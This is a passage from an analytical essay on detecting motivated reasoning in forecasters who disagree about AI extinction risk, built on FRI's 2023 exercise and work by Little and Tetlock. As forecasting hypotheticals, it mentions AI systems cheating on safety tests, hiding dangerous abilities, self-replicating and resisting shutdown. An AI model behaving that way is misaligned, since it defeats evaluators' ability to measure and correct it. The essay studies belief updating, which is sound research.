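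Kelly thinks it depends on how they do it. One method is what he calls Kripkean dogmatism, after the philosopher Saul Kripke. Suppose I believe that capital punishment deters murder. I might then reason that any evidence against this is misleading, and that since I want the truth, I should ignore it. This wrongly assumes that my belief stays justified as the evidence comes in. Once I meet strong evidence against it, I may no longer be entitled to the belief, and then I have no grounds for calling the evidence misleading. Kelly adds that a dogmatist who consults two equally reliable authorities with opposite views would end up agreeing with whichever one they consulted first.

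The participants in the experiment mostly examined the unwelcome studies more closely instead, and found real faults in them. Kelly illustrates the difference with Cebes, who doubts that the soul is immortal and hears Socrates argue that it is. If Cebes reasons that the argument must contain a mistake because its conclusion is false, he is a dogmatist. But if his doubt makes him look harder and he finds an actual equivocation, his objection is as good as anyone's. Kelly thinks this holds even if a wish rather than a doubt prompted the search, and gives the example of Robert Nozick, who openly wanted to find flaws in arguments against knowledge and free will.

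A participant can have a directional motive and still be right to reject a particular argument, so an investigator who has shown that a skeptic wanted to find a flaw in the case for risk still has to check whether the flaw exists.

*Virtuous and Vicious Selective Scrutiny* (2021) takes Kelly to be defending uneven scrutiny as rational in practice. Kelly does point out that scientists spend more effort on anomalies than on results their theory already explains, and he doesn't think this unreasonable. But he also argues that someone who looks for other explanations only when the evidence is unwelcome ends up with a skewed collection of considerations, even if they weigh each one fairly. Once they know about this tendency, he says, they should become less confident in the beliefs that have benefited from it. Yim objects that responding rationally to the evidence someone has now doesn't show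 that their earlier responses were rational. I think Kelly can accept that, since he recommends the correction for people whose past handling of evidence was uneven.

In an AI debate, this correction applies to both groups. A skeptic who has spent years finding faults in arguments for catastrophe and a safety researcher who has spent years finding faults in reassurances should each move somewhat towards the other's view.

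Kelly's defence works best for people who can say what is wrong with an argument. Many participants can't, and say only that arguments of this sort tend to fail. Kelly allows for a few such cases. Zeno's contemporaries, for instance, could reasonably reject his proofs that motion is impossible without being able to find the error. But no estimate of AI risk is nearly as certain as the existence of motion.

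*Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (Scott Alexander, 2019; first posted in 2013) offers a broader defence. A friend had complained that people lack the skill of believing arguments, that is, of accepting the conclusion of a valid argument even when it is unpopular or inconvenient. Alexander agreed at first, but later decided that having this skill would be a terrible idea, because a clever speaker can make a false claim sound convincing to someone who knows less. If false arguments in some field sound as good to someone as true ones, hearing a convincing argument has a likelihood ratio of 1, and that person should keep their prior.

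One objection to Alexander's rule is that it can protect any belief, since someone who thinks the Earth is flat can also say that clever people are good at arguing. But the rule differs from dogmatism. A dogmatist rejects an argument because of its conclusion, while someone following the rule rejects it because they can't judge arguments of that kind. They should be equally unmoved when such arguments support their own side.

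They also need a prior that doesn't rest on the same kind of argument. A skeptic who relies on how rarely technologies have caused disasters may have one. A skeptic whose estimate comes from a chain of reasoning about what a superintelligence could and couldn't do is much less justified in using the rule, and so is a concerned participant who reached 25% through theory and then ignores theoretical reassurance. I would also want them to say what would change their estimate. The skeptics who named dangerous capabilities in actual systems did this, which makes their resistance easier to defend than an unconditional refusal.

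### Predictions to record in advance

Because a weak response to the other side's arguments fits several of these explanations, the investigator also needs predictions about arguments for the participant's own side, and something further to look for:

| Explanation | Response to the other side's arguments | Response to own side's arguments | What else to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different priors | The same change in log-odds as other people | The same change in log-odds as other people | Both groups accept the evidence but remain far apart |
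| Distrust of a source | Weak if it comes from that source | Equally weak if it comes from that source | A stronger response when someone they trust makes the same argument |
| Arguments already counted | Weak if familiar, normal if new | Weak if familiar, normal if new | They can list the familiar arguments beforehand |
| Discount on a type of argument | Weak for that type | Equally weak for that type | A normal response to other kinds of evidence |
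| Different picture of how AI works | Weak if the argument assumes a mechanism they reject | Strong if it assumes a mechanism they accept | Estimates converge when both suppose the same mechanism |
| Closer scrutiny of surprising arguments | Weak, with specific faults that outsiders confirm | Strong, with few faults noticed | They accept faults on their own side when someone points them out |
| Directional motive | Weak, with objections that change from case to case | Strong, even for poor arguments | They excuse faults on their own side that they criticise on the other |

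## Why the size of an update cannot settle the question

In *Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent*, the political scientist Andrew Little (2021) showed that giving people unwelcome evidence and checking whether they move too little may not detect a directional motive at all. In his model, a motivated person moves exactly as far as an unbiased person who starts from the same number. He concluded that comparing how people with different priors respond to information has "no diagnostic value in detecting motivated reasoning".

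### How a motive can pass for a prior

Little's model gives each person both an accuracy motive and a directional motive. Suppose the world could be in any of several states, numbered i. An unbiased person with the same information would give state i the probability qᵢ. The motivated person gives it pᵢ instead, and vᵢ measures how much they like believing that state i is the true one. Little (2022), in *Information Theory and Biased Beliefs*, describes them as choosing the probabilities that maximise

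> Σ vᵢpᵢ − Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ)

The first sum grows as pleasant states get more probability. The second, called the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is zero if the person believes exactly what the unbiased person would, and it grows as their beliefs stray from that. The best compromise is

> pᵢ = qᵢ exp(vᵢ) / Σⱼ qⱼ exp(vⱼ)

The person in effect multiplies the honest probability of each state by a factor for how welcome that state is, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Nobody has to do this consciously. *The Distortion of Related Beliefs* (Little, 2019) treats a similar formula as a first approximation to any process in which both motives play a part.

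With only two states, catastrophe and no catastrophe, the formula is simpler in odds:

> reported odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio × m

The factor m equals exp(v₁ − v₀), where v₁ is the appeal of believing in a catastrophe and v₀ the appeal of believing there won't be one. So m is below 1 for someone who wants a low estimate and above 1 for someone who wants a high one. Since the order of multiplication makes no difference, m could just as well be part of the prior. An unbiased person who held that altered prior would report the same odds as the motivated person after any evidence. Little calls this imaginary person the "Fully Bayesian Equivalent" of the motivated one.

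Take a skeptic whose honest prior is 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, and whose motive cuts the odds tenfold. They report odds of 1 to 90, which is 1.1%. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 then brings them to 1 to 30, or 3.2%:

| | Honest prior | m | Estimate before | Estimate after | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 10% | 1 | 10% | 25% | 1.10 |
| Motivated | 10% | 1/10 | 1.1% | 3.2% | 1.10 |
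| Unbiased, lower prior | 1.1% | 1 | 1.1% | 3.2% | 1.10 |

The last two people give the same numbers throughout. More evidence doesn't distinguish them, because a second piece with a ratio of 3 takes both to 9.1%. The same can happen on the concerned side. Someone with an honest prior of 3.2% and a motive that multiplies the odds by ten reports 25%, and reassuring evidence with a ratio of 1/3 moves them to 10%, just as it would move anyone who honestly began at 25%.

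The equivalence also weakens a common defence against accusations of bias, which is to show that one's updates fit Bayes' rule perfectly. A motivated participant could show the same. The tiny rise in the skeptics' median during the 2023 exercise is therefore consistent with the skeptics having reported honestly, but also with their honest estimates having been ten times higher than the ones they reported.

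A motive of this kind matters less as evidence builds up. Evidence with a total likelihood ratio of 10,000 would move the honest estimate from 10% to 99.9% and the motivated one from 1.1% to 99.1%. But for an unprecedented catastrophe, evidence that strong may not arrive in time to be useful.

### Where the equivalence breaks down

The result assumes that people want a particular state of the world to be true. *(Politically) Motivated Information Acquisition* (Bronnikov, 2025) extends the formula to continuous quantities, such as a date. Bronnikov notes that some people might instead want to hold a particular probability, and that their responses can then lack a Bayesian equivalent. He finds this less plausible, since someone may want to believe in peace but hardly wants to believe that the probability of war is 0.87. This preference seems less far-fetched in the AI debate, where a forecaster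 might want to say 1% because 0.01% sounds complacent and 20% sounds alarmist. Evidence in either direction would then move them too little.

To go unnoticed, the motive also has to act only once. Suppose the motivated skeptic started from the reported 1.1% and cut the odds tenfold again after each piece of evidence. Alarming evidence with a ratio of 3 would then *lower* their estimate to 0.3%, which an investigator would probably notice.

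A more likely exception is that the motive distorts how people read the evidence. If the skeptic treats a likelihood ratio of 3 as 1.5 because it is unwelcome, they go from 1.1% to 1.6% instead of 3.2%. A concerned participant at 25% who likewise treats a reassuring ratio of 1/3 as 1/1.5 drops to 18% instead of 10%. *Motivated Reasoning and Democratic Accountability* (Little, Schnakenberg and Turner, 2022) models a similar effect in voters, whose motives weaken the link between a politician's performance and their beliefs about that politician.

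This bias shows in the numbers only to someone who knows that the proper ratio was 3. If the proper ratio was 1.5, the skeptic responded correctly. Even when the ratio is known, a weak response isn't enough to show motivated reasoning, because experiments commonly find that people move less than Bayes' rule requires on all sorts of questions, which psychologists call conservatism. It would be more suspicious if the skeptic treated unwelcome evidence with a ratio of 3 as if it were 1.5, but gave welcome evidence with a ratio of 1/3 its full weight.

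### Trust in the source

The proper ratio depends partly on how much one should trust the source of the evidence. *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation* (Druckman and McGrath, 2018) examines this problem in research on why Americans disagree about climate change. Bayes' rule doesn't require everyone to find the same sources credible. Someone motivated by accuracy can give a scientific report almost no weight, as long as their distrust of it doesn't come from the belief in question.

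Druckman and McGrath imagine a climate skeptic who sees a scientific report on human-caused warming and a news article that calls the warming a hoax. The skeptic might reject the report and accept the article to protect a belief. Another person might do the same because they have little trust in science and a lot in the newspaper. An observer would see the same behaviour and the same final opinion in both cases.

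Several experiments have this ambiguity. In one by Bolsen and Druckman, a message about the scientific consensus increased belief in human-caused climate change among Democrats and among Republicans who knew little about the subject. It did not change the beliefs of knowledgeable Republicans, who may have been resisting the conclusion or may have had little faith in climate scientists. Zhou showed each Republican participant one of eight messages in favour of government action. None of the messages increased support, and three reduced it. Even moving away from a message's position can be rational for someone who thinks the speaker is well informed but has opposing interests.

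Druckman and McGrath claim that these studies can't establish motivated reasoning about the climate, not that it is rare. They add that a person's motive affects how to persuade them. Persuading someone with an accuracy motive requires meeting or changing their standard of credibility, whereas someone with a directional motive may need a reason to stop wanting the conclusion.

The skeptics in the 2023 exercise who said they would ignore a change of mind among alignment researchers could belong in either category. Their distrust could come from a motive. Little's 2019 paper gives the example of a reader who likes a politician and sees a newspaper report that she is corrupt. Either she is corrupt or the newspaper is biased against her. The reader may have no feelings about the newspaper, but deciding that it is biased lets them keep their good opinion of her. Skeptics could come to distrust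 alignment researchers in the same way, and concerned participants could decide that reassuring experts are protecting their employers.

### When honest people move apart

Two people can see the same evidence, give it the same weight, and still end up further apart in percentage points. This is quite normal, even though it looks especially suspicious.

Movement in *opposite* directions is harder to explain. If people follow Bayes' rule and agree on how probable the evidence is under each hypothesis, they can't move in opposite directions, as *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating* notes, citing earlier work by Baliga, Hanany and Klibanoff. *Belief Polarization Is Not Always Irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) showed that they can if the meaning of the evidence depends on something else they disagree about.

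Suppose a new AI system gets a perfect score on its safety tests. If AI systems can't cheat on the tests, the score is good news. If they can, a dangerous system would be likely to produce a perfect score, while a harmless one would probably show a few ordinary faults. Two participants might agree on these probabilities of a perfect score:

| | If a catastrophe is coming | If not |
|---|---|---|
| Systems can't cheat | 20% | 60% |
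| Systems can cheat | 80% | 40% |

The skeptic thinks there is a 10% chance that cheating is possible, and the concerned participant thinks there is a 90% chance. For simplicity, assume that neither thinks the ability to cheat changes the risk of catastrophe by itself. Averaging over the two rows gives the skeptic a likelihood ratio of 0.45 and the concerned participant one of 1.76. The skeptic's estimate of the risk falls from 1% to 0.45%, and the concerned participant's rises from 25% to 37%.

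Both applied Bayes' rule correctly. Either might have a motive for their view about cheating, but moving apart is not evidence of one. An investigator would learn more by asking them about cheating before revealing the score.

### The case for still measuring updates

Some researchers still compare people's updates with Bayes' rule. *Bayesian or biased?* compared people's political beliefs with those an unbiased Bayesian would have held. People who scored higher on a test of analytic thinking tended to be closer to this benchmark, and there was little evidence that their thinking magnified political bias. This counts against the theory that clever people use their reasoning to protect their political beliefs, which predicts that they would be further from the benchmark. But it doesn't rule out motives altogether, because if the benchmark starts from the prior that people report, someone whose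 motive has shifted only that prior will match it exactly.

Little hasn't given up on detection either, as the title *How to Distinguish Motivated Reasoning from Bayesian Updating* (Little 2025) suggests. A later paper with Salvatore Nunnari, *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* (Little and Nunnari 2025), tests one method. Little and Nunnari still think a motive that changes only the prior is nearly impossible to detect, but they argue that a motive that affects which information people accept or remember should make the order of the information matter. Order doesn't matter for a Bayesian, because the log-odds add up to the same total in any order.

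In Little and Nunnari's first experiment, 1,500 Americans judged real ballot proposals after seeing which party's politicians endorsed each one and a reason for or against it. Participants rated reasons that agreed with their earlier opinion about 10 points higher on a 100-point scale, and an endorsement from their own party influenced them more than twice as much as a favourable reason did. Someone who wants their party to be right should be more likely to dismiss an awkward reason if they already know where the party stands, but the experiment found no sign that endorsements mattered more when they came first. People who sincerely think their party supports better policies would produce the same results, though an investigator judging by the size of these effects might easily have called them bias.

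### Four ways out

Subtracting a participant's log-odds before seeing a piece of evidence from their log-odds afterward cancels the honest prior and any constant motive, leaving the logarithm of the likelihood ratio the participant used. An investigator can compare that ratio with one fixed in advance or known independently, vary the motive while keeping the evidence the same, or use signals that carry no information.

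Participants can set their own standard by stating, before anyone knows a test's result, how many times more probable an alarming result would be if a catastrophe were coming than if it weren't. A skeptic who says 3 and later updates as if the ratio were 1.5 has departed from that standard, whatever the right ratio is. Bohren and Hauser (2024), in *Behavioral Foundations of Model Misspecification*, work out when people's forecasts of their beliefs and their actual updates could both come from one model of the evidence, even a mistaken one. Some combinations can't, so recording expected updates before an exchange gives an investigator more evidence than the updates alone. This won't detect bias in the stated ratio itself, and a participant may honestly depart from that ratio after finding a fault in the test.

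Experimenters can also construct evidence with a known likelihood ratio. If people know that a source tells the truth three times out of four and lies the rest of the time, its reports have a ratio of 3. Little and Nunnari object that people rarely meet such information outside a laboratory, and arguments about AI don't come with a known ratio. The closest substitute is to measure responses to two opposing arguments that independent judges consider equally strong. Even then, a stronger response to the welcome argument could come from confirmation bias rather than motivated reasoning.

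An experiment can isolate the effect of motive by changing it while keeping people's priors and the credibility of the evidence the same, so that neither can explain a difference in belief. Merola, in *What Shapes Political Information Processing?*, writes that scholars now mostly agree that a successful test requires manipulating motives experimentally, but argues that nobody has yet done so cleanly. Little and Nunnari tried this in their second experiment by randomly assigning people to argue for or against a ballot proposal. Among people who learned their side only after reading the information, an intention to vote for the proposal was about 7% more common in those who had to defend it than in those who had to attack it. The difference was nearly 12% among people who knew their side beforehand.

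The findings about a ballot proposal are a warning for exercises on AI risk, where participants may know their side from the start and spend weeks arguing for it. The warning applies to both groups, though the findings may not carry over to a question as different as human extinction. An investigator can't assign people new careers or friends to test for motivated reasoning, but can show them the same argument with its conclusion reversed.

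A signal that carries no information shouldn't change anyone's beliefs, so we can judge how people respond to it without having to work out a likelihood ratio. *The Fake News Effect* (2020), by the economist Michael Thaler, uses this idea to study trust in news. Suppose a participant thinks there is a 50% chance that AI will reach some milestone by the end of 2032, and a source that may be truthful or lying says it will happen later. From the participant's point of view, a truthful source and a lying one were equally likely to say that, so their trust in the source shouldn't change.

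The message gives participants no reason to change their trust in it, even if a motive has already shifted their date, because it refers to their own midpoint. Little's unbiased equivalent would have the same midpoint and no more reason to change their trust. Confirmation bias is also a poor explanation for a change in trust, since "later" and "earlier" fit the participant's prior equally well. Even so, Little and Nunnari report that people in Thaler's experiment tended to trust messages that would move their beliefs in the direction they wanted. With informative evidence, ordinary mistakes in updating can easily hide an effect like this. The test would still miss a motive that had only shifted the participant's date.

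## Recording expected updates before the exchange

In its 2023 collaboration, FRI asked participants to set their own standard by saying in advance how far particular events would change their views. FRI and the participants came up with about 250 possible cruxes. Participants then spent around ten minutes on each of 33 of these and around an hour on each of four.

### Four numbers for each crux

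Call the catastrophe U and the crux C. Each participant gives three probabilities: P(U), their present risk estimate; P(C), the chance that the crux happens; and P(U|C), the conditional forecast, which is the risk estimate they expect to hold if it does. The estimate they should hold if the crux doesn't happen follows from these, because the present estimate has to be a weighted average of the two conditional ones:

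> P(U) = P(C) × P(U|C) + (1 − P(C)) × P(U|not C)

Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a concerned participant who puts the risk at 25%, thinks a crux has a 20% chance of happening, and would lower the risk estimate to 6.2% if it happened. The cases where it happens contribute 0.2 × 6.2, or 1.24 percentage points, to the 25. The other 23.76 points have to come from the 80% of cases where it doesn't, so the participant's risk estimate in those cases, P(U|not C), is 23.76/0.8, or 29.7%.

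This participant has therefore committed to lowering their estimate to 6.2% if the crux happens and raising it to 29.7% if it doesn't. The second commitment is easy to forget, because a deadline that passes quietly doesn't feel like news. But it prevents people from treating every outcome as support for their view. Someone who would be more worried if an AI system passed a test for dangerous abilities has to be at least slightly less worried if none does.

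The wording of the question also matters. Suppose the US government passes strict rules on AI. The rules might reduce the risk, but their passage might also mean that AI had become alarming enough to need them. A participant could report only the effect of the rules or their whole view of a world in which such rules exist. FRI thinks most people reported the whole view. An investigator should ask for the whole view explicitly, because participants' later estimates will also reflect everything they have learned.

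### Checking that the numbers fit together

Some combinations are impossible. A participant can't estimate the risk at 1%, give a crux a 10% chance, and say they would move to 50% if it happened. That possibility alone contributes 5% to the risk estimate, so the formula would make P(U|not C) negative.

FRI collected 647 sets of forecasts and asked people to revise any that were incoherent. It dropped six sets that stayed incoherent, and seven more that it took to be mistakes because they implied a risk of exactly 0% or 100% if the crux didn't happen. The 13 dropped sets were only 2% of the total, though random answers would sometimes pass the coherence check.

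Coherence also limits how much a skeptic can expect to update. Someone whose estimate is 0.1% can't think there is more than a 10% chance that it will ever rise above 1%, so small expected updates from the skeptical group are not a sign of stubbornness. One skeptic in the project ran into a similar constraint after guessing that there was a 50% chance that events over the next seven years would change their estimate, almost certainly upwards. They realised this might mean their estimate was already too low, and multiplied it by ten.

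### Measuring how much of a promise someone kept

Suppose the crux happens and the participant in FRI's example goes from 25% to 18% instead of 6.2%. The comparison uses log-odds:

| | Risk estimate | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 25% | 0.333 | −1.10 |
| Promised | 6.2% | 0.066 | −2.72 |
| Actual | 18% | 0.220 | −1.52 |

The promised change is −2.72 − (−1.10) = −1.62, and the actual change is −1.52 − (−1.10) = −0.42. Dividing 0.42 by 1.62 gives 0.26, so the participant made about 26% of the promised change. The promised change implied a likelihood ratio of about 1/5 for the evidence, while the actual change implied a ratio of about 1/1.5.

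The same calculation works for a skeptic. In another of FRI's examples, someone at 1% expects to move to 3.37% if a crux happens. If they moved only to 1.4%, they would have made 27% of their expected update. The skeptic would have moved 0.4 percentage points and the concerned participant 7, but both would have fallen short by nearly the same proportion.

Other news may change the estimate before the crux resolves. If the concerned participant has already moved from 25% to 22% for unrelated reasons, the investigator can apply the promised ratio to the new odds, which gives a target of 5.3%. Participants may also anticipate the answer. Someone who has come to think the crux 80% likely should already be at about 11%, so the announcement should produce only a small further change. Participants should therefore record their current P(C) and P(U) at regular intervals, or an investigator may mistake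 an early update for a missing one.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ranks cruxes by value of information, which is how much a participant expects to learn from the answer. FRI calculates how much the participant would learn from each possible answer and weights it by how likely they think that answer is. The amount learned is the expected improvement in the participant's log score, a scoring rule based on the logarithm of the probability they gave to what actually happened. A crux has little value if the participant thinks the event is almost impossible, even if it would transform their estimate, or if the event is likely but would barely affect them. In an example from FRI's online repository, a skeptic called Eve gives a 15% chance to a question about AI-driven cyberattacks, but her risk estimate would stay at 3% if the event happened, so the question's value to her is zero. The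 crux in the 25% example has about 5% of the value of being told whether the catastrophe will happen, which was typical of a concerned participant's best question.

Participants who predict that they won't update can pass this test by not changing their minds. Of the 37 questions, 17 had no value of information for the median skeptic, compared with seven for the median concerned participant. Many of those answers are probably sincere, since a question about the growth rate of the US economy may have little to do with extinction. But someone protecting a conclusion could predict no update on every question and pass. One remedy is to ask every participant to name at least one observation that would change their log-odds by 1 or more. The method can't assess anyone who can't name one.

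### Why each participant has to say what the evidence means

One of the four longer questions asked whether world output would, in some year up to 2070, exceed its previous record by more than 15%. The concerned group put the probability between 15% and 75% and the skeptics put it between 0.1% and 11.2%, so the two groups' ranges did not overlap.

They disagreed just as much about what such growth would mean, but not along group lines. Ten participants would become more worried about existential catastrophe, eight would become less worried, and four wouldn't change. The concerned group split six to five, with the majority saying the growth would reduce the risk.

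| | P(C) | P(U), implied | P(U\|C) | P(U\|not C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vincent | 35% | 30% | 60% | 13.9% |
| Stella | 52% | 10% | 1% | 19.8% |

Vincent and Stella are both in the concerned group. Vincent thought that economically useful AI and AI capable of destroying the world would have a lot in common, so explosive growth would be a sign of danger. Stella had read the resolution rules, which exclude anything produced by AI outside human control, so growth that counted would mean people had learned to control very powerful systems. She found it hard to see how a catastrophe would follow.

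Suppose the growth happens and an investigator has assumed it is alarming news. When Stella drops to 1%, she will seem to be explaining away unwelcome evidence, even though she is doing exactly what she said she would. If she rose to 15% instead, she would appear responsive while departing from the update she said she would make. Group medians are no better as a standard. The median concerned participant would be at 26% after such growth and 19.75% without it, which fits neither Vincent nor Stella.

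### The dangerous-capabilities crux

The question that promised to reduce disagreement most concerned METR, an organisation that tests whether advanced AI systems could pose catastrophic risks (in 2023 it was called ARC Evals). It asked whether METR or a similar project would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could plan their own replication, acquire resources and avoid being shut down "in the wild". The median concerned participant gave this a 25% chance and the median skeptic 1%. The individual forecasts show what the medians hide:

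| | Group | P(C) | P(U) | P(U\|C) | P(U\|not C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim | Skeptical | 0.1% | 0.02% | 5% | 0.015% |
| Gus | Skeptical | 3.5% | 0.5% | 5% | 0.34% |
| Blake | Skeptical | 15% | 0.2% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael | Concerned | 31.5% | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |
| Ume | Concerned | 6% | 60% | 3% | 64% |

Kim and Gus made the boldest promises among the skeptics. Gus thought such a finding would mean that people were building systems that were hard to control and on their way to acting independently. Kim feared an AI that spread like a virus and couldn't be hunted down. Gus promised to treat the finding as evidence for catastrophe with a likelihood ratio of about 10 to 1, and Kim promised about 260 to 1. These promises are useful for detecting motivated reasoning because they would be hard to keep for someone determined to hold a low estimate, and a failure to keep them would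 be obvious.

Ume's answer was that apparently terrible news would lower their estimate from 60% to 3%. Ume doubted that anyone would dare to test such abilities in an open enough setting, and thought a dangerous system clever enough to have them would probably hide them. If a system did demonstrate them, the most likely explanation was that it was aligned and cooperating. Had Ume not explained this in advance, an investigator who saw the estimate fall might have suspected almost anything.

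Even if all participants update as they forecast, the disagreement will hardly shrink. Blake and Yael were the median pair on FRI's measure of how much the question would reduce disagreement, and the gap between them would narrow from 22.7 percentage points to an expected 21.5. If the answer is yes, the gap would widen, because Yael's estimate would rise by almost eight points and Blake's by almost nothing. Most of the expected convergence comes from the concerned group becoming slightly less worried if the answer is no. The right comparison is therefore between each participant's actual update and the one they forecast, since two people can remain far apart even if both update as they said they would.

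The deadline is 31 December 2030. Testing these promises will require both a ruling on the question and new estimates from the participants.

### What Tetlock's experts did when they lost

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who also worked on the 2023 collaboration, had earlier tried a similar test on political experts. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he describes asking them how confident they were in their own understanding of a country or region, how likely various outcomes would be if they were right, and how likely the same outcomes would be if a rival view were right. The last two answers give a likelihood ratio, so Tetlock could calculate how much each expert's confidence should change once the outcome was known.

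Suppose an expert is 70% sure of their own view, and says that a government has an 80% chance of falling if that view is right and a 20% chance if the rival view is right. If the government survives, the expert's confidence should drop to about 37%, because survival was four times as likely under the rival view.

When their predictions came true, experts generally gained about as much confidence as their own earlier estimates implied, but when their predictions failed, they generally lost much less than those estimates implied. This shortfall was larger among those Tetlock calls hedgehogs, who explain most things with one big idea, than among foxes, who draw on many. Experts also tended to remember their earlier forecasts as closer to what had happened than they were, which is a good reason to keep a written record.

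The experts who had lost offered a fairly small set of defences. Both sides of the AI debate could use them, as these invented examples about the METR question show:

| Defence | A skeptic after a "yes" | A concerned participant after a "no" |
|---|---|---|
| The conditions weren't met | The test was nothing like the real world | Nobody ran a proper test |
| Something unexpected intervened | A company had removed the safeguards | New rules slowed everything down |
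| It almost went the other way | The model barely passed | One model came very close |
| Only the timing was wrong | This was due in the 2050s, with defences in place | It will happen in 2032 |
| It was the right mistake to make | False alarms do harm too | Better to worry too much than too little |
| Unlikely things happen | A 1% chance came up | A 25% chance never meant it would happen |

Two further defences are that politics is too unpredictable for any forecast to test a theory, and that the question was never a good one. An expert who believed politics was that unpredictable should not have been so confident to begin with.

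Any of these defences might be true. Perhaps nobody will run a proper test, as Ume predicted. But people whose forecasts succeeded rarely used the same arguments, even though a forecaster can be right by luck or only just right, and this counts against the losing experts. An investigator can check whether people apply the defences consistently by showing the whole list to both groups and asking which items apply. Someone with a consistent standard should sometimes admit that a successful forecast was nearly wrong.

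Tetlock's result is stronger evidence of motivated reasoning than a weak response to an argument, because the experts fell short of a standard they had set themselves. But they could have done so out of pride, to protect a favourite theory, or because they honestly believed their original probabilities had been careless. The experts whose forecasts proved right also had reason to re-examine their probabilities, but much less incentive.

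### When a broken promise means little

People's conditional forecasts may not be firm enough to hold them to. FRI asked participants the same question twice, and they spent about ten minutes on it the first time and about an hour the second. The question described two AI-caused disasters by 2030, the first killing at least 10,000 people or doing $1 billion of damage, and the second, within three years, about ten times as bad. After ten minutes, the median concerned participant expected to raise their forecast to 37% if this happened, but after an hour they expected to lower it to 17%. One concerned participant's conditional forecast was 90% and another's 6%.

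The METR question also had a short version, worded slightly differently. Between the two versions, the median concerned participant's P(C) dropped from 40% to 25%, and the median skeptic's expected estimate after a "yes" rose from 0.25% to 1%. Someone who predicted their update in ten minutes could therefore fail to match it simply by thinking harder. Asking the same question twice before the exchange, a week or two apart, would show how much each person's answers vary without new evidence. If they later update less than they predicted, a shortfall no larger than that variation shouldn't count against them.

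Kim's forecast has some of this looseness within a single answer. In the written explanation, Kim described the risk of disaster rising about a hundredfold, but the numbers Kim gave rose 250-fold. A participant who later moved to 2% could fairly claim to have updated as the written explanation predicted, despite missing the numerical forecast.

Participants can also move further than they said they would, as some of the concerned group did after the policy news of 2023. The median concerned participant had expected to be at 20% if the US adopted at least four of twelve proposed AI policies, and at about 23% otherwise. Rosenberg and colleagues add that there is little evidence on whether anyone is good at conditional forecasts. Since people sometimes move too far towards the other side, a single case of moving too little could be ordinary error. Error would be a much harder explanation to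 defend if someone tended to update less than they predicted on unwelcome cruxes but as much as they predicted on welcome ones.

A crux may also resolve in a way that nobody had pictured. When two people consider whether an AI will resist being shut down, the one who expects dangerous AI may imagine a system defying a powerful government, while the other imagines a trivial incident that technically meets the criteria. They could give very different conditional forecasts and still respond identically to the same event. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked how hard it would have to be to shut down the AI in the METR question. The AI might only need to restart from spare copies, or it might need to break into secured computing clusters, which would be far harder than anything else the question required.

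Several skeptics anticipated this problem. James pointed out that a model might only barely have the three abilities, that the question didn't require it to harm anyone, and that a "yes" would probably lead people to strengthen their safeguards. Blake suspected that evaluators would get a "yes" by pushing a model into the behaviour under artificial conditions, and said their own forecast would be far lower if the question required a model to do these things unprompted. Eve thought safety organisations had strong incentives to announce that the criteria had been met.

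James, Blake and Eve wrote these reservations down in 2023. If the answer turns out to be a weak "yes" and they barely update, they will be applying a standard they had already stated. The same objection from Gus or Kim would be less convincing, though Kim did say that much would depend on whether the result was "real" or only a toy demonstration. To use such reservations, an investigator can split the crux into a weak version and a strong one, collect a conditional forecast for each, and have someone from neither group decide which happened. A shorter exercise should also use a crux that resolves within weeks, such as the result of a safety evaluation due for publication before the last session. Most of FRI's deadlines were around 2030, which left little chance of comparing expected updates with actual ones while the participants were still together.

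## Measuring responses to arguments for and against

Most of FRI's cruxes won't resolve until around 2030, but an investigator can already measure how participants respond to arguments. During the exercise, the investigator can give each participant arguments on both sides, record the participant's estimate after each argument, and compare how far equally strong arguments moved it. This can reveal a motive that changes how people read the evidence, but not one that has only shifted their prior.

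### Preparing the arguments

The arguments should come in pairs, one alarming and one reassuring, that are alike in length, clarity, credibility of source and type of reasoning. The type matters most, because someone who distrusts all theoretical arguments would otherwise look biased. In the survey that ended the 2023 exercise, Rosenberg and colleagues collected arguments that would fill all four places in a better design:

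| | Alarming | Reassuring |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical | Almost any goal gives an AI reasons to gather resources and avoid shutdown | Extinction requires many separate things to go wrong |
| From experience | AI has progressed faster than expected | People have brought other dangerous technologies under control |

Someone who discounts theory should respond weakly to both theoretical arguments. Someone protecting a low estimate of the risk should respond weakly to both alarming arguments, and someone protecting a high estimate should respond weakly to both reassuring ones.

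Matching the arguments and sources on each side takes a lot of work. In *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right, symmetry thesis, or rigidity-of-extremes*, Bowes, Clark and colleagues (2025) compared how American liberals and conservatives respond to political evidence. They tested 26 pairs of opposing statements and 46 possible sources on 2,012 people. They kept pairs in which one statement appealed to the left and the other to the right, and sources that both sides trusted about equally. Researchers with rival theories then had to agree on every choice, which left four pairs. One of these paired a statement that the national economy does better under Democratic presidents with a statement that state economies do better under Republican governors. Organisers of an AI exercise could likewise ask a few people from each group how much they trust each source, and drop any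 source on which the groups differ sharply.

The order of the arguments should be random, so that tiredness or a strong first impression doesn't always favour the same side. At least one session should contain no argument. Participants still give their estimates again, which shows how much the estimates vary without one.

The investigator also needs to know how strong each argument is. They can show it to a panel of people outside the exercise who have no public position on AI risk, and take the panel's median change in log-odds as its strength. However, the panelists might share a bias, such as a distrust of long arguments. Alternatively, the investigator can describe the evidence without revealing its conclusion ("a survey of how past technologies turned out") and ask participants by what factor it would multiply or divide their odds. This measures strength by each participant's own standard,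 but it works better for evidence than for arguments, which are hard to judge without reading them.

### The regression

With these numbers, an investigator can estimate how much of each argument's strength people actually used:

> posterior log-odds = a + d × prior log-odds + b_C × strength (if confirming) + b_D × strength (if disconfirming) + error

Strength is the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio, so it is 1.10 for an argument with a ratio of 3 and −1.10 for one with a ratio of 1/3. A confirming argument supports the participant's existing side, so it is a reassuring argument for a skeptic and an alarming one for a concerned participant. Each argument's strength enters only one of the two strength terms, and the other is zero.

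For a Bayesian who agrees with the panel about every argument, a is 0 and the other three coefficients are 1. Departures from those values mean different things:

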